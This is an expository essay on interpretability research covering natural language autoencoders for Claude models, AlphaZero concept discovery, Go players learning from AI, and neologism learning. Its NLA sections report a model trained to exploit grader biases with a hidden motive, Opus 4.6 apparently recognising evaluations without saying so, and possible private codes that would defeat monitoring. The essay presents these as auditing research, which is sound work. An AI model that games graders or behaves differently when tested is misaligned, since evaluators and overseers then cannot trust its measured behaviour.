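where p is the probability that the verbalizer now gives the description, p₀ is the probability it gave after the warm start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a description has become 100 times as likely, the log ratio is about 4.6. A verbalizer that invented its own notation would pay a much larger penalty, because the notation would have been extremely unlikely at the start.

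These choices also favor human concepts. The verbalizer starts with another language model's guesses, phrased in human terms, and the penalty makes it less likely to produce a new word for something new. It can still combine ordinary words in new ways, so it is much less restricted than a concept dictionary.

### What the unexplained part could contain

After the main training, the NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, so their reconstructions missed 20–40% of the variance.

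The unexplained variance could include many concepts. Suppose the total variance is 100 units and one concept's direction accounts for 0.5 of them. If every description left that concept out, the FVE would fall by only 0.005. An FVE of 0.8 leaves 20 units unexplained, enough for 40 concepts of that size if their directions are at right angles to each other. Variance also doesn't measure influence, so a concept that accounts for little of it could still determine an answer.

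But the remainder may contain much less than this, because some of it could be noise and some could be information that the description contains but the reconstructor fails to use. The explained part also doesn't consist of facts that a reader could learn from the text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) audited an NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B by changing 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time. The reconstruction got detectably worse for only about 2% of them. The test isn't very sensitive, so the true figure is probably higher, but the score seems to depend mostly on the general topic.

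### Rhymes, Russian and hidden motives

The best evidence for NLAs comes from cases where researchers checked a description by other means. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and descriptions of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, scaled the difference between the results, and added it to the model's activation.

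This worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other completions were less coherent. When the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme, although this worked consistently on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5.

A second experiment is evidence that these edits can do more than make a mentioned word more likely, which might be all the mouse edit did. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded. Adding the resulting difference made odd answers much more common, even though the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

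NLAs also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in other languages. In one case the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began its reply, and before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its developers had trained it to exploit the biases of the automatic graders used in training, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. An automated auditor had to find the motive behind dozens of odd habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, in both cases without access to the training data. But the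 verbalizer began as a copy of the suspect model, so its information about the biases may have come from its own weights. In that case, its output would still help an auditor, but would not show that the verbalizer had found the motive in the activation.

### Does Claude know when it is being tested?

Companies test models in staged situations before release, and the results mean less if a model behaves well only because it recognises the test. NLA descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised some tests without mentioning it. Anthropic reports signs of this in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The figure for real conversations on its website was below 1%.

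These percentages are the share of transcripts in which at least one description indicated awareness of a test, not a measure of the strength of any belief in the model. The researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript. If the mentions were independent, a rate of 0.6% per description would be enough to flag 26% of transcripts, since 1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26. However, the low rate in real conversations is good evidence that the mentions weren't simply random.

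Mentions of testing became more common when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pushed the model's activations along a direction associated with being evaluated, and less common when they pushed the other way. They also rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, which tended to reduce the model's measured awareness of being tested and did not increase it on any of eleven evaluations.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but deny that these results show the state is a belief about being tested. A state that tracked artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way. Their caution has some support in the original data, where the method flagged two of 50 real coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The descriptions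 may therefore sometimes reflect the topic of testing.

### Finding a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld also object more generally that a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. Suppose a description links a state with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words alone may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, the score would barely change if the description said instead that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The score depends on the reconstruction the text produces, so the text's truth matters only if it affects that reconstruction.

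Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a related point. Take any NLA with verbalizer V and reconstructor R, and let σ be a rule that swaps "reward" and "penalty" wherever they occur. Apply σ to everything the verbalizer writes, and undo it before the reconstructor reads the text:

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

Swapping the meanings leaves every reconstruction and the score unchanged, but anyone who reads the text normally would now take it to mean the opposite of what it meant before. No reconstruction score can therefore guarantee that the words have their usual meanings. The proof doesn't show that trained NLAs swap meanings, and the warm start makes such a reversal unlikely.

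Denamganaï describes an experiment in which Zhang and Turner gave an NLA a warm start on deliberately implausible descriptions. After the main training, its FVE was 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of an NLA with an ordinary warm start. But a judge found 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary NLA. Training on reconstruction did not correct the effect of the implausible descriptions, and even 7.6% is very low. The experiment used a small model, so the figures may not apply to Claude's NLAs.

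Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly constant during training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to verify an individual claim. They recommend reading NLA output for themes and checking any conclusion by other means.

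Šekrst and Geld reply that other ways to check a description are scarcest when they are most needed. If a production model has a hidden goal, nobody planted it, so nobody can supply the right answer. The steering experiments partly meet this objection because they test how changing an activation affects the model's behaviour, not just how well the activation is reconstructed. But they don't fully confirm the original description. Adding a "penalty minus reward" direction might change the model's answer much as a new instruction would, whatever the original activation represented.

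### How much can a reader learn?

Denamganaï tested directly whether a reader can use the NLA's descriptions to tell true statements from false ones. For each conversation with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model wrote a short true account and up to eight false versions, each with one or two claims changed. A second language model then tried to pick out the true account using only the NLA's description. For comparison, it also tried with the transcript. The score is the share of false versions ranked below the true account, counting ties as half, so guessing gives about 0.5.

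| What the judge read | True account against other conversations' accounts | True account against altered versions | Same, with evidence from the wrong conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLA description | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 |
| Transcript | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 |

The last column shows how well the judge could guess from the accounts alone. From that baseline, the description closed (0.615 − 0.563)/(1 − 0.563) ≈ 12% of the gap to a perfect score, and the transcript closed over 99%. For a second model, Gemma-3-12B, the description closed about 26%. The descriptions were good enough to identify the conversation but added little about its details.

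In a harder test, the model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt. The transcript alone couldn't show whether the hint had changed the answer, so Denamganaï used runs without the hint to work this out. A linear probe could recover this information from the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered very little.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) try to reduce invented details by first reconstructing the source text from an activation, then having a separate model that was not trained for the task answer questions about the reconstruction. Their system recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general content than the strongest alternative, and up to 9.3 points more of the details. Researchers can also catch some mistakes more easily by comparing the reconstruction with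 the real input.

### What would happen to a concept with no English name?

All the successes with Claude involved familiar ideas, such as rabbits, Russian, rewards and tests. Verbalizers can also handle some activations unlike those they were trained on. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, formed analogies by adding and subtracting activations, and the verbalizer's descriptions mostly named the right answer. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a verbalizer single features from a sparse autoencoder and sometimes got passable explanations, though they don't know why this works. But the answers to the analogies also had ordinary names, and most features had an English label to compare with the explanation.

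A language model might use a concept that has no name. For example, it might learn to recognise a subtle rhythm of clauses that no linguist has noticed, and use it to predict the next word. This rhythm might be most common in legal writing.

The verbalizer would probably write something like "formal legal prose", which the reconstructor could use to get fairly close to the right activation. The description would look correct on a court ruling but wrong on a recipe with the same rhythm. That mismatch would be the best clue to the new concept, but a reader who knows that NLAs often invent details would probably dismiss it as one of those.

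The verbalizer might instead quote or imitate a passage with the rhythm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw descriptions that copied sentences from the input. Several such passages could help a person learn the concept, but a single quotation has many properties, and a reader wouldn't know that its rhythm was the relevant one.

A third possibility is that the verbalizer and reconstructor develop a private code in which "formal legal prose" means the rhythm itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes, since reconstruction got only slightly worse when they paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French. These tests are good at detecting codes that depend on exact wording, but they could miss this one, because the reconstructor might interpret a French phrase for legal prose the same way.

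Replacing the reconstructor is a better test, since one trained separately wouldn't have learned the code. In Dingeto's small artificial models, whose contents were known exactly, private codes appeared in all five standard training runs. With an independent reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Denamganaï found no sign that private conventions helped the Qwen NLA's own reconstructor distinguish true accounts from false ones. Gemma's own reconstructor did 12 percentage points better than an outside one when the true account kept its original wording, but not when it was paraphrased. A researcher could learn from a failed swap that the words have an unusual meaning, but not what that meaning is.

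Finally, the description might leave out the rhythm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that some information may be "unverbalizable", and give the example of a model that cannot put its hidden trigger into words. But an omission is weak evidence that a concept has no name. In Denamganaï's experiment, the descriptions left out the hint's influence even though one short English sentence can state it, and the probe detected that influence only because the researcher knew what to label.

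To look for an unknown concept, a researcher could collect the reconstruction errors, h − ĥ, from many texts, where h is the network's internal state and ĥ is its reconstruction from an English description, and look for recurring directions. If changing the state along one of these directions altered the model's behaviour, she would know that the descriptions had missed something the model uses, but not what it was.

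## Did AlphaZero learn chess concepts that no human had?

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that nobody had named, first in a 2023 preprint and then in a 2025 journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. Because such concepts have no names or descriptions to work from, the researchers searched AlphaZero's network for useful directions that seemed to be missing from human chess, then tested whether grandmasters could learn them from examples.

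They use "superhuman knowledge" to include both knowledge that people lack and new ways of reasoning with knowledge people already have, but not sheer computing power.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each possible move, and a value, which estimates the game's result. The search uses both to explore a tree of possible moves and replies, and AlphaZero plays the first move of the best line it finds.

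The tree also contains the lines that AlphaZero rejected. Chess plans take several moves, so Schut and colleagues compared whole lines instead of single positions. If AlphaZero prefers a line because its pieces become more active, some quantity in the network should be higher along that line than along a rejected one. If it prefers the line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, the quantity should be lower.

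### Finding a direction without a label

Let zₜ⁺ be the activation at one layer after t moves of the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ the activation after t moves of a rejected line. The method looks for the direction v that solves

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …

such that v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t up to T

where T is the length of the line. Minimising the total weight favours directions that use few units, which is meant to exclude irrelevant information. A direction made entirely of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the two sides need to differ by some minimum gap. Suppose the gap is 1 and the layer has two units:

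| Position | Chosen line | Rejected line | Gap with v = (1, 0) | Gap with v = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 − 2 = 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| After two moves | (4, 2) | (2, 3) | 4 − 2 = 2 | 6 − 5 = 1 |

Both directions pass, but (1, 0) has a total weight of 1 and (1, 1) has a total weight of 2, so the method selects (1, 0) over (1, 1).

To reduce noise, Schut and colleagues compared each chosen line with several rejected ones, including some that branched off from it later. They also used only positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it disagreed about the best move. The two versions differed by 75 rating points (the stronger would score about 61% against the weaker), so any concept behind the disagreement had probably appeared late in training.

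Finding a direction this way proves very little. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 units, so a direction that satisfies only 50 comparisons almost always exists, even if the activations are random numbers. They therefore looked for other positions in which the same direction separated the chosen line from a rejected one at every step. They call these positions prototypes of the concept.

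### Can a weaker network learn from the examples?

Their first filter was teachability. For each candidate concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained this earlier version to match the finished network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

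They also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, since any lesson from a stronger player might help. Students learned a concept faster from its prototypes than from these random positions. For the concepts shown in the journal version, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that AlphaZero took 10,000 to 250,000 further steps of self-play to reach.

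This is good evidence that the directions group positions usefully. The students picked their moves without search, so they can't have improved by calculating further ahead. But students taught from a concept's prototypes also did better on random positions than students taught from random positions, so some of what they learned was apparently general chess skill.

### Novel compared with what?

The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network. They calculated the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to rebuild every activation in the set. For example, the activations (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) have a rank of 2 because the third is the sum of the other two.

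| Layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games had the higher rank at layers 19 and 23, so Schut and colleagues concentrated their search there. The raw positions from the two sets of games had almost equal rank, which is evidence against the simplest explanation, that AlphaZero's games contain more varied positions. Schut and colleagues treat rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts. But the difference of 412 at layer 19 doesn't mean that AlphaZero has 412 extra concepts, because one concept can affect many directions, and some directions may not correspond to any concept.

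They then gave each candidate direction a novelty score:

novelty = (error when rebuilding v from human games) − (error when rebuilding v from AlphaZero's games)

Suppose a candidate's vector is v = (0.6, 0.8), and the main direction is (1, 0) in human games and (0, 1) in AlphaZero's. The human direction can reproduce only the first number, which leaves an error of 0.8² = 0.64. AlphaZero's direction reproduces only the second, which leaves 0.6² = 0.36. The novelty score is the difference, 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. A candidate passed if its score stayed above zero regardless of the number of main directions used. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates survived both filters.

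The novelty score is the weakest part of the method. Both sides of the comparison are AlphaZero's activations, so the score measures which positions people reach, not which ideas they have. Grandmasters might understand a plan but rarely get the chance to use it, and the plan would then look new. A plan that no human has thought of might also look familiar, because human games may contain many positions where it was available and AlphaZero's network would respond to it even though neither player saw it.

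The test may also be biased towards novelty, because the candidates came from AlphaZero's games, which would probably rebuild them better than human games would. Schut and colleagues could check this by running the whole search on human games. If directions found in human games usually failed the test, passing it would be stronger evidence of novelty.

### Four grandmasters

For the human study, Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters from the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts over three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase they looked for the best move. In the second they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and in the third they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

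| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

(The journal version prints the fourth player's last score as 7 of 15, but the gain of 6 points it reports fits 7 of 16.)

All four grandmasters improved, by 11 puzzles in total. The first improved by five and the fourth by only one. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random, so the later ones weren't systematically easier, but with 12 puzzles each, luck could still make a large difference.

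Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The journal version gives an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error seems too small. With this mix of rises and falls, and changes that add up to 11 puzzles, it can't be lower than about 0.32, which puts the gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. A cruder test gives a similar result. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. The improvement is probably not just luck, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published standard error implies.

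### Did they learn the concepts?

Even a reliable improvement could have come from something other than the concepts. No grandmaster took both tests without the teaching in between, and the journal version doesn't add such a control group. In that version, Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may have primed players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general, but they think this is less likely with elite players, who look for such moves anyway.

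That reply is not very convincing. The puzzles came from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so the obvious move was probably wrong unusually often. A player who noticed this could improve on the puzzles for every concept without learning any of the concepts. Since the puzzles had no labels, this general lesson would also have been easier to pick up than three or four separate ones.

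In the experiments with student networks, some students learned from random AlphaZero positions as a control. The grandmaster study lacked this control, but some grandmasters could also be taught with random positions. An easier option would be to leave one of each player's concepts out of the teaching phase and test it at the end. If scores on that concept rose as much as scores on the others, the players had learned something general.

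The scoring is another problem, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero plays better than any person, so this is reasonable when its move is clearly best, but some positions have several moves of nearly equal strength. A grandmaster who found a different good move would get no credit, and one who learned which of several equally good moves AlphaZero tends to choose would seem to have improved. The players' comments in the preprint include disagreement with a move that AlphaZero rated best. Another chess program could settle much of this by measuring how much each player's answer worsened the position.

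### Bishop to g5

A grandmaster scored 0 out of 4 on one of the concepts before being taught it and 2 out of 4 afterwards, and so seems to have learned it. Schut and colleagues tentatively describe this concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, often by improving the position of one's own pieces.

In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead. Black can drive the bishop away by advancing a pawn to h6, and it then retreats to e3. The only difference from the grandmaster's line is that Black's pawn is on h6, which leaves the king a little weaker. In one continuation, White can then gain an advantage by giving up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, a sacrifice that loses if the pawn is still on its original square.

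In the second puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn advance in front of its own king. The grandmaster called that advance "not natural". Schut and colleagues admit it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They also compared the direction with known chess concepts and found links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces, but these links only partly describe it.

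In *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blogger on the chess website Lichess doubts that the grandmaster lacked a concept. The blogger analyzes the bishop move and points out that players often know an idea, and even notice it in the position, but reject it because they miss a critical move several steps later. On this view, AlphaZero found the bishop move because it calculates better. Provoking a pawn weakness is a familiar idea, as Schut and colleagues agree.

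The blogger's explanation fits this puzzle well, but it can't easily explain the student networks, which improved without any calculation. It also doesn't explain why the grandmasters improved. A dozen worked examples would not make elite players much better at calculating, but might persuade them to calculate moves they would normally dismiss.

### New concepts or old ones in new places?

Schut and colleagues partly favour that last possibility. They suggest that people develop expectations about which concepts matter in which positions, whereas AlphaZero's different experience leaves it freer to combine concepts. For example, AlphaZero seems to give less weight to the value of the pieces, and it switches more readily between the two sides of the board. In another example, most players would continue attacking the enemy king with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back and slowly regroups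 on the other side, which is the only way to keep the advantage.

Every part of that plan is familiar, but a new concept can be made of familiar parts. The concept of a smartphone, for example, combines older ones such as telephone and camera. The combination is a concept because it groups cases in a way that is useful again later. By this standard, the student networks are better evidence for new concepts than the grandmasters' surprise, because what the networks learned from one set of positions helped them with others.

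AlphaZero may instead have the same concepts as a grandmaster but weight them differently. Suppose a player gives a queen a weight of 9 and a safe king a weight of 4, while AlphaZero gives them weights of 8 and 6. They would often choose different moves, and examples could teach the player to adjust the weights without teaching a new concept. The published results fit this explanation about as well as they fit new concepts. To distinguish the two explanations, one could train a simple model to predict AlphaZero's choices from a long list of known concepts with adjustable weights. If adding a direction from AlphaZero's activations still improved the predictions, that direction would be a better candidate for a new concept, at least relative to that list.

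The results for the five concepts on which nobody improved are also hard to interpret. With four puzzles before and four after, a player could understand a concept and still show no gain. The grandmasters had limited time and could only study the lines they were given. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies, which would show them why a tempting alternative fails.

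### Move 37

Move 37, Kim's example of machine knowledge, comes from Go, a game in which two players place stones on a grid and try to surround territory. AlphaGo played the move in March 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022) report in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

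The move was a shoulder hit, which places a stone diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) quotes David Silver, who was with DeepMind's team at the match. He says players learn from an early age to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Some people thought the operator had placed the stone wrongly. Silver regards the move as an idea that was outside human knowledge and has since become part of it.

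Move 37, AlphaGo's shoulder hit on the fifth line, was a new use of a familiar kind of move. Its low probability doesn't make it a new concept, because a terrible move can be just as improbable. To acquire a concept from it, a player would need to recognise other positions where the move works and others where it doesn't, rather than just remember that AlphaGo once played it. Even then, one could call the result a correction to an old concept, since the shoulder hit has turned out to be useful in more places than people thought.

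A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. Silver recalls that during 40 days of training it rediscovered the sequences that people play in the corners of the board, which they had refined over many centuries. It later dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study. But a better corner sequence is not necessarily a new concept either, because a player can memorise it without understanding why it is better.

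### What did Go players learn from machines?

Thousands of professional Go games let researchers look for human learning from AI on a much larger scale than in chess. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, it used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was than if they had played KataGo's choice. By this measure, the quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–2017.

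Watching AlphaGo seems to have contributed little to human players' improvement. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found almost no improvement between AlphaGo's debut and the release of open-source programs that players could use for analysis. After that release, the gap between humans and machines narrowed, mainly in the first 50 moves. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), a study of elite chess players, summarises earlier research on Go that put the gain at about two percentage points in less than two years, with younger players improving more.

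Bilalić and colleagues also cite a natural experiment with the kind of comparison group the grandmaster study lacked. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. This makes it much more likely that the programs caused the improvement, though it doesn't show what the players learned from them.

Three results together are strong evidence that players learned something they could apply to new positions, rather than just memorising the programs' moves. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement in the other 60%, although players could have memorised some of those moves from a different program. Players also improved in moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game is unlike any before it, and in their replies to an opponent who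 had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.

Shin and colleagues also report that novel moves became more common and much better. They define a novel move as the first one that makes a game's sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the database. With familiar moves before AI as the baseline, their estimates for the quality of moves, in percentage points, come to:

| | Before AI | After AI | Improvement |
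|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | 0.50 | 1.11 |

Novel moves improved almost twice as much as familiar ones, but they started out worse and were still very slightly worse afterwards. They are also very easy to make, since even a blunder counts if nobody had made it at that point before. More than half of them came before the tenth move, and 99% of opening sequences were new by move 21. The table therefore shows that professionals became better at departing from known sequences of moves. This could be due to new concepts, more confidence in old ones, or checking their experiments with a program before the game.

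The change looks smaller over a longer period. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and classified each by its first two moves. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, but within a few years the pace of change had returned to its level before AlphaGo, and no new family of openings appeared. Openings had changed far more in the early twentieth century, without any machines. Beheim concludes that people and programs had largely converged on the same openings.

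Two moves are too few to reveal most of what a player understands. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) instead measures how strongly the different parts of a board position depend on one another. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, players kept more of these interdependent positions on the board after AI arrived than before, and came close to the level of the programs. This change appears across many positions, so it looks more like a new concept than a single surprising move does. But it may again be an old concept used more boldly. Strong players have always known that a fight in one corner can affect another, and they may have learned from the programs that they could leave more such fights unresolved.

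## Can new words stand for a network's concepts?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess concepts learned them from examples alone, because the concepts had no names. In a position paper, Hewitt and colleagues argue that interpretability needs names for such concepts. They want people and machines to share a vocabulary of new words, or neologisms, some for human concepts that machines should learn and others for machine concepts that people should learn.

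### The case for new words

The argument for new words assumes that humans and machines divide the world into different concepts. If networks were converging on human concepts, existing words would eventually be enough.

The next premise is that a familiar name encourages confirmation bias by making it easy to stop looking. For the sentiment neuron, Hewitt and colleagues propose the label "sentiment" with a small M for "machine". This may not reduce the bias much, since the label keeps the familiar word. A completely invented name would carry less bias but give no hint of what the unit does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a sensible limit: new terms become useful where existing concepts leave an important distinction unresolved.

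Finally, a useful word is specific enough to inform people but general enough for them to reuse. "Doomscrolling", for example, describes a particular habit but applies to many people on many evenings. A complete account of a network's calculations is too specific to reuse, and "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is too vague to predict many moves. Chess players developed words such as "fork" and "pin" by playing and discussing the same games, and Hewitt and colleagues expect people will need a similar vocabulary to understand AlphaZero.

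They accept that a new word only lets people refer to a concept, and that understanding it is a separate problem.

### Would a long description do?

One objection to new words is that people often extend their knowledge by combining old ones, so a longer description should do the same job. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a description may exist for any concept, but reply that it could be too cumbersome to use. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

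This reply explains why people abbreviate, but much of the objection still holds. If a description exists, a researcher can write it once and attach a new word to it, but the explanation is still in the old vocabulary. New words matter more when a concept's description is too long for anyone to use, or when people can learn the concept only from examples. In the second case, the word must also get its meaning from the examples.

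### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, developed a way to do this with language models. Neologism learning adds one embedding, the list of numbers with which a token enters the network, and leaves everything else alone:

1. Add a new token and start it with the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single".
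2. Collect questions and add a request to each, such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" is the new token.
3. Pair each question with a chosen answer that shows the concept and a rejected answer that shows the model's usual behaviour.
4. Freeze the model and adjust only the new embedding, so that the chosen answers become more likely and the rejected ones less so.

Let c be the amount by which training has raised the log probability of the chosen answer, and r the same for the rejected answer. The loss is

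loss = −log σ(β × (c − r)) − log σ(β × c)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is a fixed scale, say 0.2. Before training, c and r are both 0 and the loss is 0.69 + 0.69 ≈ 1.39. If c rises to 10 and r falls to −5, it drops to 0.05 + 0.13 = 0.18. The second term is there because the embedding could otherwise succeed just by making the rejected answer less likely. With c = 0 and r = −15, the first term is still 0.05, but the total is 0.74.

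Since the rest of the model is frozen, it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent from the prompt.

### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt and colleagues trained words for seven concepts in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, using 2,100 examples for each. They then asked the model what each word meant, which they call self-verbalization, in two ways. They asked it for synonyms, and they gave it a questionnaire of twelve prompts and had a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condense the answers into a single instruction.

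A model can easily make up a definition, so they checked the results with plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the synonym or the long description and measured whether the same behaviour followed:

gap closed = (new score − usual score) / (training examples' score − usual score)

For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 787 words, and the training examples for short answers averaged 90. Answers of 55 words would close (787 − 55)/(787 − 90) = 105% of the gap.

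| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The 83% figure is surprising because the training data contained no descriptions of the concepts. Yet after learning a word from examples of wrong answers, Gemma wrote that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

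However, plug-in evaluation tests whether a description produces the right score, and a description of a different concept can do that. For example, the training answers for the wrong-answer word were factually incorrect, but the long description was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters. It closed 127% of the gap, presumably because the language model that rated the answers for wrongness also gave high scores to gibberish.

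The long descriptions also weren't entirely Gemma's own. When asked what flattery answers were like, Gemma called them "almost robotic" and "overly formal" in one reply, but praised the user heavily in others. In its summary, Gemini asked for warm compliments, so it may have inferred the concept from Gemma's behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the "like" concept. Such a summary is still useful, but it is partly another model's interpretation of examples.

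Many of the synonyms seem to describe the word the embedding started from. The "like" token started as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that process images. When asked directly about learned tokens, a model usually treated them as the tokens they had started from. In a simple arithmetic task, the model could reliably describe what it had learned once the question kept the context used in training.

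### The word "lack"

The most striking synonym, "lack", came from an early, informal experiment. The researchers had trained a word on single-sentence answers, and they asked Gemma for ten synonyms of it. The reply included the false claim that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Hewitt recalls in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that the researchers first took the reply for a negative result.

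Hewitt and his colleagues then added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its recipe for tiramisu became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt thinks "lack" captures the terse tone of the new word better than "single-sentence" does. He and his colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they look unrelated to a human reader but have a similar effect on models.

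The effect is probably not just a response to an odd request, since asking for a "record" answer only changed the average from 42.9 sentences to 42.8. But "lack" lowered the average to 15.8, closing only 65% of the gap between 42.9 and 1.2, while "statement", a much more natural synonym, closed 86%. "Lack" also works on Gemini, so the association isn't peculiar to one model, though both models come from Google and may have learned it from similar data.

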